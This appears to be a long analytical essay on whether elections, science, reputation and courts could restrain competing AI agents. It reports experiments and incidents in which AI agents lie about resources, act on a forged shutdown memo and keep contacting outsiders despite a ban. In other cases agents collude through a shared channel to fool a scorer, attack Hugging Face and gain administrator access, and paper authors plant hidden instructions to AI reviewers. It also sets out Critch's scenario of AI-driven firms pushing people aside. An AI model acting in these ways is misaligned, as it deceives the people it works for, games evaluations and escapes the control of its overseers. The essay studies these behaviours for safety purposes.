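Agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that research claims must be testable. Emergence AI describes the 98% approval as a "rubber-stamp" pattern with little real dissent. The voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined the proposer, and the agents cast fewer than six votes per proposal on average. The remaining three agents may have disagreed with many laws but never had a chance to vote on them.

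Agents in the Gemini town voted to add twelve articles to the constitution, but crimes kept rising. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to trade votes for credits or favours, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only one completed trade, in which two agents supported each other's proposals. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

The mixed town had the most disagreement. One agent, Mira, cast the decisive vote for her own removal. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that she also voted to remove her partner after both had turned to arson. Two Gemini agents, Mira and Flora, committed 91% of the crimes there, so removing them probably did more to reduce crime than any law. Crime levelled off as seven of the ten agents died, so this is weak evidence that the survivors learned restraint.

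Losing a vote is also much more dangerous when the majority can delete an agent. In Przeworski's model, losers accept the result partly because they keep something while in opposition. An agent that a vote could delete has good reason to resist, but agents in these towns could not because the administrator enforced every result.

### How much the towns show

The experiment tested whether agents could make laws and obey them. It did not test whether election losers would let a rival take power, because none of the towns elected a government. It also can't show that voting prevented crime in the Claude town, because there was no Claude town without voting to compare it with.

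Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the general pattern was consistent, but it published figures from only one run of each. Its crime counts are also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson and count 237 in the mixed town, but the company had earlier reported 352. They also give Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

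The instructions encouraged some of the conflict. Each agent had a need for influence and was told that asserting dominance by punching or intimidating others would help satisfy it, but also that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, and the "resource strategist" to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. All the towns had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed hundreds. But they do make the totals a poor guide to how often agents would turn to violence without such prompting.

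Crime alone doesn't seem to explain the end of the Grok town, although several press reports blame the town's crime wave. Agents in this simulation die only when they run out of energy or when others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill. Theft may have contributed to the Grok agents' deaths by leaving victims unable to recharge. But the Gemini agents committed far more crimes and all survived, and the GPT-5-mini agents died out with almost no crime.

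The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but some of them lied. Akkil and colleagues checked claims against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which agents asked others for help while lying about how little they had. This was more than in any other town, but the agents there lived much longer than those in two of the other towns, so they had more time to lie. The count also treated one false appeal to five agents as five cases.

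The company also concludes that Claude agents picked up coercive habits from other models in the mixed town. Its evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. That looks more like retaliation against an offender the town had failed to stop than a habit learned from other models. Grok agents changed more. Their violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. If that result holds up in other runs, the mix of agents in an electorate may matter as much as its laws.

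### Voting on a false alarm

In September 2026, Emergence AI released results from a second experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Inc. Russia, the experiment had eight towns, and agents could amend the constitution with the support of 70% of those still alive. The Grok town again died out on the fourth day, this time because all ten agents ran out of energy.

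On the tenth day, the researchers showed the remaining agents a forged memo from the town administrator, which claimed that people were preparing a law to shut them down. No town checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, agents in the Gemini town passed a law to preserve their legacy, and over the next five days they approved several constitutional changes, including abolishing their central bank. Some DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes another scenario, in which agents voted to kill another agent based on false information they hadn't verified.

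A delay between proposing a law and voting on it would have given agents time to check the memo. Human constitutions often require such a delay, or a second vote, before an amendment takes effect. Both safeguards would be easy to add to a system of AI voters, but a delay helps only if some agents use it to investigate.

Agreement among the agents also made them harder for people to control. The Claude agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, divided up the work and got replies from four people. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions.

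## Science and scholarship: rivalry through argument

The agents that received a forged memo could vote on how to respond, but voting could not establish whether the memo was genuine. Science is the most developed human institution for settling questions of fact, and researchers compete in it for posts, money and recognition. Being first to make a discovery is a positional good, since only one person or team can have it. Yet researchers rarely use force against each other, and their rivalry produces knowledge that anyone can use.

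### Credit for being first

In 1676, the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram that nobody else could read. This let him prove later that he already had the idea in 1676, without helping his rivals in the meantime. He revealed the solution in 1678.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists earn credit for a finding by disclosing it before anyone else does. Under this priority rule, a researcher who keeps a result secret may lose the credit to someone who publishes first, so the wish for status gives scientists a reason to share what they know.

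A scientist needs to be right as well as first to publish. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Ronald Vale and Anthony Hyman describe a second step, validation, in which other scientists judge whether a finding is correct and worth pursuing. This can take years, often longest for the most original work. Rivals have good reason to look for errors at this stage, because a scientist can also build a career by showing that a famous result is false.

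Disputes over who made a discovery first can be bitter. Hill and Stein (2025) recall in *Race to the Bottom* that Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought so publicly over the discovery of HIV that two national governments had to settle the dispute.

### What a refuted theory costs its author

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science progresses by refuting theories, and that this is much safer than the way other animals learn. An animal that wrongly expects a predator to be harmless may die of its mistake, whereas a scientist can simply discard a wrong theory. As in Przeworski's account of elections, losers can accept defeat because they don't lose everything. A scientist whose theory is refuted keeps a salary and a laboratory, and can adopt the better theory.

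Scientists still suffer for being wrong, though much less than the losers of a war. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that after scientists had to retract a paper, others cited their earlier work about 10% less.

Scientists who lose an argument can also keep making their case, which sometimes helps everyone. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and in the 1960s most geologists accepted that the continents move. Kitcher (1990) uses this case in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* to argue that a scientific community may be better off if some of its members back the weaker theory.

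### Why ambition spreads researchers out

Kitcher's problem is that sensible people who look at the same evidence may all choose the same method. Suppose eight chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, which have at most a 50% chance of success, or build models by guesswork, which has at most a 30% chance. Only one of the methods can work. The first chemist on a method achieves half of its maximum chance, and each further chemist halves the remaining gap. If *n* chemists use X-rays and *m* build models, the chance that someone succeeds is

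0.5(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 1/2ᵐ).

Kitcher also supposes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. The table shows what happens as chemists move from X-rays to models.

| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds | Each X-ray user's chance of the prize | Each model-builder's chance of the prize |
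|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% | – |
| 7 | 1 | 64.6% | 7.1% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 71.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 74.7% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 75.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |

If each chemist picks the more promising method, all eight use X-rays and probably fail. A chemist who cares only about the prize does better by switching to model-building, since a lone model-builder has a 15% chance of winning. Others follow until three are building models. At that point, switching would lower an X-ray user's chance of winning from 9.7% to 7.0% and a model-builder's from 8.8% to 8.2%, so no one switches. Although each chemist acts selfishly, the community's chance of success ends up within half a percentage point of what the best possible division would give.

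This can fail if a method needs several people before it produces anything. If one or two model-builders had no chance, nobody would leave the X-ray group by themselves, even though three who left together would each raise their chance from 6.2% to 8.8%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this because they can move a whole team at once.

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains why a scientist who comes second gets nothing, even in a close race. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding it would attract too many people to the weaker approach. Suppose two independent programmes have an 80% and a 50% chance of success. If every success earns the same reward, the stronger programme's expected reward is 1.6 times the weaker one's. If only the first success is rewarded, and each programme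 is equally likely to come first when both succeed, their expected rewards are 60% and 30% of the full reward. The stronger programme's expected reward is now twice the weaker one's, so more researchers will join it.

Both arguments assume that people can recognise a correct answer. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Felipe Romero objects that many published findings don't hold up when someone repeats the work, and that the priority rule discourages people from checking. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider add that credit depends on how news spreads, so if two people make a discovery at about the same time, the better-connected one may get the credit.

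### Haste, fraud and stubborn schools

Racing to be first can make scientific work worse. Hill and Stein studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They used facts known in advance, such as how many papers already discussed a protein, to estimate how important its structure would be. Structures at the 90th percentile of expected importance were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished the more important structures over two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

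Competition probably explains part of the link between a protein's importance and poor-quality research, because the link was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. Important proteins might also be harder to study. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Paying some researchers to work without competing to publish first would reduce this waste, but it would also remove a reason to hurry when speed matters.

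Rivals are good at exposing fraud in results they care about. Around 2001, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published celebrated papers on molecular electronics. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, and outside physicists noticed identical random noise in graphs from supposedly different experiments. His employer, Bell Labs, fired him in 2002. Less famous results may go unchecked, because a second laboratory gets little credit for repeating them.

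The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Only 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. One remedy is for journals to accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of psychology papers published this way supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap.

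Peer review, in which experts assess a paper before publication, is a weaker filter than its reputation suggests. In 2014, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. Reviewers can also be fake. That same year, the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers after uncovering a ring that used false identities to review papers and cited its own members' work. This was a Sybil attack, which is also a threat to votes among AI agents.

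The persistence that helped continental drift can also protect bad ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields in which an eminent life scientist had died early. The scientist's collaborators then published less in the field, while outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader, even though nobody had forbidden it.

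### Papers written by machines

Language models have made papers much easier to write, but they haven't made checking them equally easy. Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated from sudden changes in vocabulary that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many may only have wanted better English. Suchak and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying pattern in papers that used one American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. Researchers published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 between January and early October 2024.

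Reviewers use the same tools. Pangram, which sells software that detects machine-written text, judged that language models had written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A successful entrant in the MIT negotiation competition had used a similar trick on opposing agents.

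Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe this as an arms race in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*. Authors use AI to submit more papers, so journals use AI to review them, and any advantage is likely to be temporary. They give no figures for journals, but their reasoning also fits the flood of requests in the job-queue experiment. Automated review could clear the backlog and still let errors through, especially if the reviewing model misses the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the paper. Another response is to restrict submissions, as the main online archive for computer science papers did in late 2025 when it stopped taking survey and opinion articles that no journal or conference had reviewed.

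### Debates with only one winner

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI agents argue for survival instead of working together. The debaters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models at the time. Each round, every agent saw the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. In the competitive version, the agents read in their prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first.

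Another language model rated the agents for self-praise, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. The rivalry score below is the average of these four ratings, so a higher score means worse behaviour. A fair judge, also a language model, scored the proposals on their merits and gave advice after each round.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a fair judge |
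|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions | Correct answers | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| | Rivalry score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factual accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Rivalry score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Rivalry score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition did the most damage on the essays, which had no correct answer. The rivalry score more than quadrupled, and factual accuracy fell by almost half. On the search questions, agents behaved only a little worse and accuracy fell by four percentage points.

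The fair judge improved behaviour on every task but halved the share of correct answers on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its feedback made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. The scoring rules may have contributed, because they required the judge to grade how confident an answer sounded.

The agents could also judge each other by voting each round for the worst proposal, with eliminations as the debate went on. This restrained them about as well as the fair judge did, with rivalry scores of 0.59 on the proposals and 0.70 on the essays. But scapegoating, or criticising an opponent in order to survive, increased with each round, rising on the essays from 0.08 in the first to 0.42 in the third. Human reviewers who compete with the authors they assess face a similar temptation. A third kind of judge, which favoured one agent whatever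 it wrote, led to more flattery.

It is unclear whether the losers accepted defeat. Ma and colleagues told each agent afterwards that it had lost and gave it a questionnaire. In groups of four, the models accepted the punishment at least 98% of the time. In groups of ten, with a more detailed questionnaire, the same four models answered at least 92% of the time that someone else deserved the punishment more. As in the wargames, the models may just have been playing a part.

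### Reviewing, sharing and doubting

AI agents can also divide up a search when no prize is offered. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 while generating 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

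For comparison, independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. They had to search the core code, while about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the group found roughly five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable. Anthropic also calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, so the independent agents added only nine flaws to the group's total. The experiment didn't include a group that worked without peer review, so it can't show whether reviewing helped.

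Agents did much worse when each held a different piece of the evidence. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three facts in favour of the first, and each knows one fact in favour of the second that the others don't. Each agent prefers the first candidate because it knows three facts in favour of the first and only one in favour of the second, but together they know four facts in favour of the second and three in favour of the first.

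Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. After a discussion, a majority of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. For the other models, the figure was 17% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from a single coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because agents didn't mention what they alone knew, or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree.

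Human groups make the same mistake. Credit for being first gives a researcher some reason to speak up, and Anthropic describes no such reward in its experiment. But scientists competing to be first also hold back data until they can publish, so competition could either improve sharing or reduce it.

Agents also have to doubt what others tell them. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so an agent that compared them could identify the liar. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

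Making models more suspicious would help them catch a liar, but it could also make them ignore the one honest colleague with a decisive fact. Anthropic argues that peer review, courts and markets help people with both problems by rewarding honesty and penalizing lies, without making anyone a better judge of truth.

### What argument can't settle

Evidence could show that agent A's job needs 60 hours of computing time and agent B's needs 70. But the cluster has only 100 hours, and the evidence can't settle whose job should wait. Agreeing on the facts would remove one reason to fight, disagreement about who would win, but it wouldn't solve a commitment problem.

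Argument alone doesn't settle which scientists get telescope time or grant money. Astronomers ask for several times more observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope than is available, so a panel ranks their proposals and the director of the institute that runs its science programme makes the final decision. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by drawing lots among proposals that meet its standard. Rejected applicants may think they had the better case, but they don't control the telescope or the money.

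Argument also works best when nobody powerful cares about the answer. Hobbes observed that people don't dispute geometry because it threatens no one's interests. If a theorem about triangles had conflicted with somebody's right to rule, he wrote, that person would have burned every geometry book within reach. In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and won Stalin's support. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov opposed him with better evidence but died in prison in 1943, and the state suppressed genetics altogether in 1948.

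## Whether these institutions would hold for AI systems

Vavilov's evidence could not protect him, because Soviet science had no power over the state. Markets and elections also keep rivals at peace only while something outside them stops the strongest player from ignoring the result. People built these outside supports over centuries, for rivals who each have one body, one name and roughly similar strength. AI systems lack several of these supports, could acquire some, and might do better than people on a few.

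### Brin's proposal

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, argues that rivalry under fair rules can restrain AI systems as it has restrained powerful people. He first developed the idea for the internet. *Disputation Arenas* describes science, democracy, courts and markets as arenas that make selfish ambition useful to the public in two phases. Rivals first prepare in private, in laboratories, companies, party meetings and lawyers' offices. They must then compete under common rules, for example in an election or a trial, where the better argument or product often wins. Brin likened the critics in a free society to immune cells that each look for a different threat, so one catches what another misses.

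*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin 2023) adds sports to the list and applies the idea to AI, with three conditions. The most powerful systems should be separate individuals, because systems that are merged or controlled by one owner can't be rivals. The separate systems should earn rewards, such as memory and processor time, for exposing each other's faults. A system that grows while behaving well should reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none gets too big for a fair contest. In a shorter version, published in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin), Brin compares the arrangement to setting lawyers against each other and suggests that people refuse to do business with an AI system that has no ID. Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

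Critics object that this assumes much of what it is meant to achieve. AI systems would have to compete without using force, and a developer who could reliably build systems that obey that rule would already have solved a large part of the safety problem. Brin can answer that people aren't born law-abiding either, and that institutions make them so. But institutions could do the same for AI systems only if they had an enforcer that the systems couldn't overpower.

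Another objection is that nothing in the scheme makes AI systems care about people. They could check each other's honesty in their own dealings and ignore dealings that involve people. People would have some influence while they controlled the rewards or could spot errors that machines missed, but both advantages may shrink as the systems improve. Brin concedes that some system will try to cheat, and says there comes a point when "you must trust your children".

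Some critics would prefer one carefully designed system to many competing ones. They worry that two systems with firmly different ideas of what is good for people might each conclude that the other must be eliminated. But people with incompatible religions live under the same laws, and a single system has no rival to notice its flaws. The choice depends partly on which failure people could still correct, a conflict between systems or an unnoticed flaw in a single one.

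A reader of Brin's 2023 post asked what would happen if some AI systems were built to resist monitoring. Brin replied that human society is full of clever criminals and oligarchs who try to do the same. But the police who pursue these people are about as clever as they are.

Rewarding AI systems for exposing each other also requires a judge who can tell true accusations from false ones. Suppose a successful accusation earns 10 units of computing time. If the judge wrongly upholds one false accusation in ten, a liar gains an average of 1 unit per attempt, and a fine of just over 1.1 units for each rejected accusation means that lying loses computing time on average. If the judge does no better than chance, true and false accusations succeed equally often, and no mix of rewards and fines can encourage one without the other. Brin hopes that AI rivals will catch faults that people can't see.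 For such faults, the accuser would have to supply proof that people can check, such as a short program that makes the hidden flaw appear.

### A lasting identity

A court can punish someone next year for a fraud committed today because the same person will still exist. It can't count on this with an AI agent because, as Anthropic points out, people can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at will. According to Identity Digital (2026), a company that manages internet domains, an agent also gets new credentials each time it moves to another platform. An agent with a bad record may therefore be able to leave it behind.

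Several projects aim to fix this by tying agents to domain names, the addresses that websites use. Identity Digital launched one in April 2026. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, is joining a project to identify who is behind an agent on the web.

Another project, the Agent Name Service, came from GoDaddy, which sells domain names and already runs a working registry. An agent can prove that it holds the secret key for a particular domain, and others can check its registration against a log (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*). The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, adopted the service on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations. The specifications are still drafts.

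A registry like this can establish who answers for an agent, but it can't guarantee that the agent is honest or that the same model still runs under that name. A firm may also be able to register many names. Registration is voluntary, and an agent that has escaped its owner's control won't register, so the registry would restrain it only if shops, banks and servers refused unregistered agents.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

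An agent's name deters it from cheating only if it would lose something by abandoning that name. Suppose a trusted agent earns 20 a week, while customers give an unknown agent only small jobs worth 5 a week for its first ten weeks. An agent that cheats and starts again under a new name loses 15 a week for ten weeks, or 150 in total, so it comes out ahead only if cheating brings in more than 150. Customers could deter more cheating by making the trial period longer, but honest newcomers would then earn less for longer too.

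Reputation could deter cheating more strongly among copies of an AI system than among people. If a thousand copies trade under one name and one of them cheats, the loss in this example is 150,000, far more than a single cheat is likely to gain. But the loss deters a copy only if it cares about the other copies or their common owner. A shared name can also mislead customers when the owner changes the model behind it. Fable 5 formed cartels more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, so experience with one would have been a poor guide to the other.

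If each agent counts as a separate party, agents mostly don't meet the condition of repeated dealings. Many stop running when their task ends, and Anthropic says that agents enter a market with "no colleague who remembers them". In the production game, cooperation between the Gemini agents faded as the last round approached, and an agent that works for a single afternoon is always close to the end of its dealings.

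The agents' principals last longer than the agents do, however. Two firms that trade every week deal with each other repeatedly even if they use new agents each time, as long as somebody keeps a record and the agents consult it. Agents might do this better than people, since an agent can read the whole history before every deal. But the agent would also need a reason to care about deals that later agents will make.

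### Something to lose

Threats of prison or death do little to deter software that its owner can restore from a backup. The threat of losing computing time, permissions or money can still deter an agent, but only if it expects to need them. If the operator is going to delete an agent on Friday whatever it does, a penalty next month won't deter it. The law can more easily penalize the agent's principal, who has a business and a bank account, but this restrains the agent only if it acts to avoid the principal's losses.

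Deposits are the simplest remedy. An agent or its principal hands over money before a deal and loses it if the agent is caught cheating. If the market's operator catches only half of all cheats, the deposit, like the fine for sabotage, has to exceed twice the gain from cheating. That is workable for a shipment of goods but not for control of the whole cluster, because no agent could deposit twice what the cluster is worth.

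### Separate and roughly equal rivals

Rivals can check each other only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose each of ten AI systems misses a certain kind of fraud 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss the same fraud about once in ten million cases. If they are copies that make identical mistakes, all ten miss it 20% of the time. The research organisation Gradient Institute warns that such failures are hard to spot because a shared error looks like agreement. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor come from a different family of models than the agents it watches.

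This is a problem for Brin's third condition. Splitting a large system in two makes each half smaller, but both halves start with the same aims and blind spots. Brin also mentions animal-like reproduction, which mixes the traits of two parents, but he doesn't explain how it would work for software.

In one respect, power is easier to equalize among agents than among people, because the operator of a cluster can give each agent exactly 50 hours, while no government can give its citizens equal strength or talent. But the limit holds only inside the cluster. An agent whose owner buys ten times as much hardware elsewhere can run ten times as many copies, and no operator has authority over both sets of hardware. Brin's plan needs someone with the power to break up the largest system, and that system would have the most to gain by resisting.

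### Courts and enforcers

Within a company, the operator can usually act as Hobbes's common power, because it controls the machines. Agents that belong to different companies depend on ordinary courts, which are slow. The average American civil dispute takes 344 days to resolve, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*.

Internet Court, which 27 companies launched in July 2026, is one attempt to fill the gap. Two agents record their terms and put money in escrow, where a neutral system holds it until they have done what they promised. If they disagree, several language models examine the evidence and give a verdict. Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, a Croatian article, reports that a verdict takes minutes and that a case might cost a few cents. The founders offer it for disputes too small to justify a lawyer,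 such as one over $10,000, and don't claim to compete with the courts. These are the companies' own claims, and use has been limited so far. One social platform, for instance, uses the technology to assess disputed images.

The court's power comes from the escrow. A losing agent can't refuse to pay, because it has already handed over the money, but the court can't take more than that. If an agent has 100 in escrow and could gain 1,000 by breaking the deal, it does better by breaking it. The judges may also be easy to manipulate. Some researchers have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and a party to a dispute could do the same in its evidence. Using several models as judges gives some protection, but less if they share a weakness.

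Other projects are more modest or less advanced. The American Arbitration Association supports the Legal Context Protocol, which attaches a digital fingerprint of the agreed terms to a payment. The fingerprint lets both sides verify the terms later but doesn't determine whether the agreement is enforceable, according to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), the financial technology company Circle plans to have AI jurors and human arbitrators review disputed work by agents, but its chief executive did not describe the system as live in October.

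AI systems might need enforcers less than people do if they can inspect each other's code or bind themselves to a promise. Until they can, they depend on governments and hardware owners to enforce agreements. A government can seize a firm's computers, but it can't easily reach copies of an AI system in a country that refuses to help. If an AI system became stronger than any government, no court for AI agents could force it to accept a verdict.

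### Time to respond

Many human safeguards work only because rivals act slowly. A court can freeze a bank account before a thief empties it, and voters can organise against a government preparing to cancel an election. AI agents can act within seconds, so people may learn of a fight or theft only after it is over.

Operators can slow agents down deliberately. Stock exchanges halt trading for a few minutes when prices fall sharply, and the operator of a cluster could delay any command that would lock out another user. A firm that slows its own agents may lose business to one that doesn't, so delays work best when all firms must impose them. AI monitors could also react as fast as the agents they watch, as long as the monitors don't collude with those agents.

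### Agents that combined against their developer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. The company intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying more to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer than to get the answers.

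The agents quickly built some of the supports that Anthropic finds missing from agents' dealings. They adopted names, reminded each other of promises, and agreed on words for claiming a task, vetoing a step or calling a halt. One agent became a manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The arrangements sometimes broke down into conflict, but they let the group do things that its members probably couldn't have done alone.

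Some of this cooperation relied on agents with little to lose, either because they believed they had already spoiled their own scores or because they had almost used up their budgets. Recruiters pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would inform the other agents. In one message, a recruiter told an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss".

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. He suggests this may be because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for these tests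 and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the same models might behave better in normal use.

These agents were not strictly rivals, since one agent's success didn't lower another's score, so the case doesn't refute Brin, who wants AI systems to compete and to earn rewards for reporting each other. But it suggests that the rewards may have to be large. If ten systems split a theft worth 100 equally, each gets 10, so a reward of 11 gives any of them a reason to report the others. Agents that share a method of cheating don't have to divide the gain. If passing the test is worth 100 to each agent, the reward has to exceed 100 however many agents take part.

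People also had little time to intervene. The agents found and confirmed a general way to cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read what the agents sent in about five days. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period they studied and excluded questions about its safeguards. Towards the end of that period, the agents gained administrator access to the system they had used for their messages. OpenAI's power as an enforcer depends on control over its own machines, and this access showed that its control was not secure.

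### Conflict, collusion and exploitation

A developer might respond by training agents to distrust their peers. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that preventing one failure can encourage another. Training agents to take orders from other agents helps them share large jobs, but OpenAI believes it also contributed to the Hugging Face attack by making agents too ready to defer. Training agents to compete may teach them to fight and exploit each other. Training them to resist exploitation may make them harder for people to correct.

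Suppose an agent gives way to any request from another agent with the same fixed probability. Two agents with clashing jobs fight if neither gives way, and a forbidden scheme succeeds if at least six of ten agents independently agree to join. Raising that probability makes fights less likely but makes the scheme more likely to succeed.

| Chance that an agent gives way | Chance that two agents fight | Chance that the scheme succeeds |
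|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 80% | 4% | 97% |

No setting makes both failures rare. To avoid both, agents have to treat requests differently, giving way to a colleague with a better claim to the server but refusing one who proposes a break-in. This takes judgement about the request and about who is making it. Mythos 5 seemed to show some of that judgement when it settled the language dispute. But Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of the same model coordinating through public code repositories across test runs, without authorisation. A model can therefore be good at settling disputes and still cooperate when it shouldn't.

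Anderson doubts that adding another language model to grade agents' conduct would solve this. If harmful behaviour still earns high rewards in training, agents will face pressure to do it more subtly, or to collude to hide it from the grader. Training that rewards short messages could also lead agents to write in ways that people can't follow.

Testing agents one at a time isn't enough either, because agents that look harmless individually can cause harm together. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and giving them to separate agents. The monitoring systems didn't detect the plan because it wasn't visible in any single piece.

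### Peaceful competition that pushes people aside

People could lose even if AI systems compete without fighting or colluding. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that can manage a company's staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every firm adopts it. The most automated firms trade more and more with each other, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help.

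At first people benefit, because goods become very cheap. Low prices also make it hard to bring a case against the firms, since competition law is mainly about harm to consumers. The firms soon act too fast for regulators or even their own boards to follow. By the time people realise the firms no longer serve them, they are too dependent to shut the firms down. Eventually the firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

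Critch argues that this result doesn't depend on which firm or machine takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off and someone else takes the lead. Correcting or shutting down a single AI system might therefore change little, because another would take its place.

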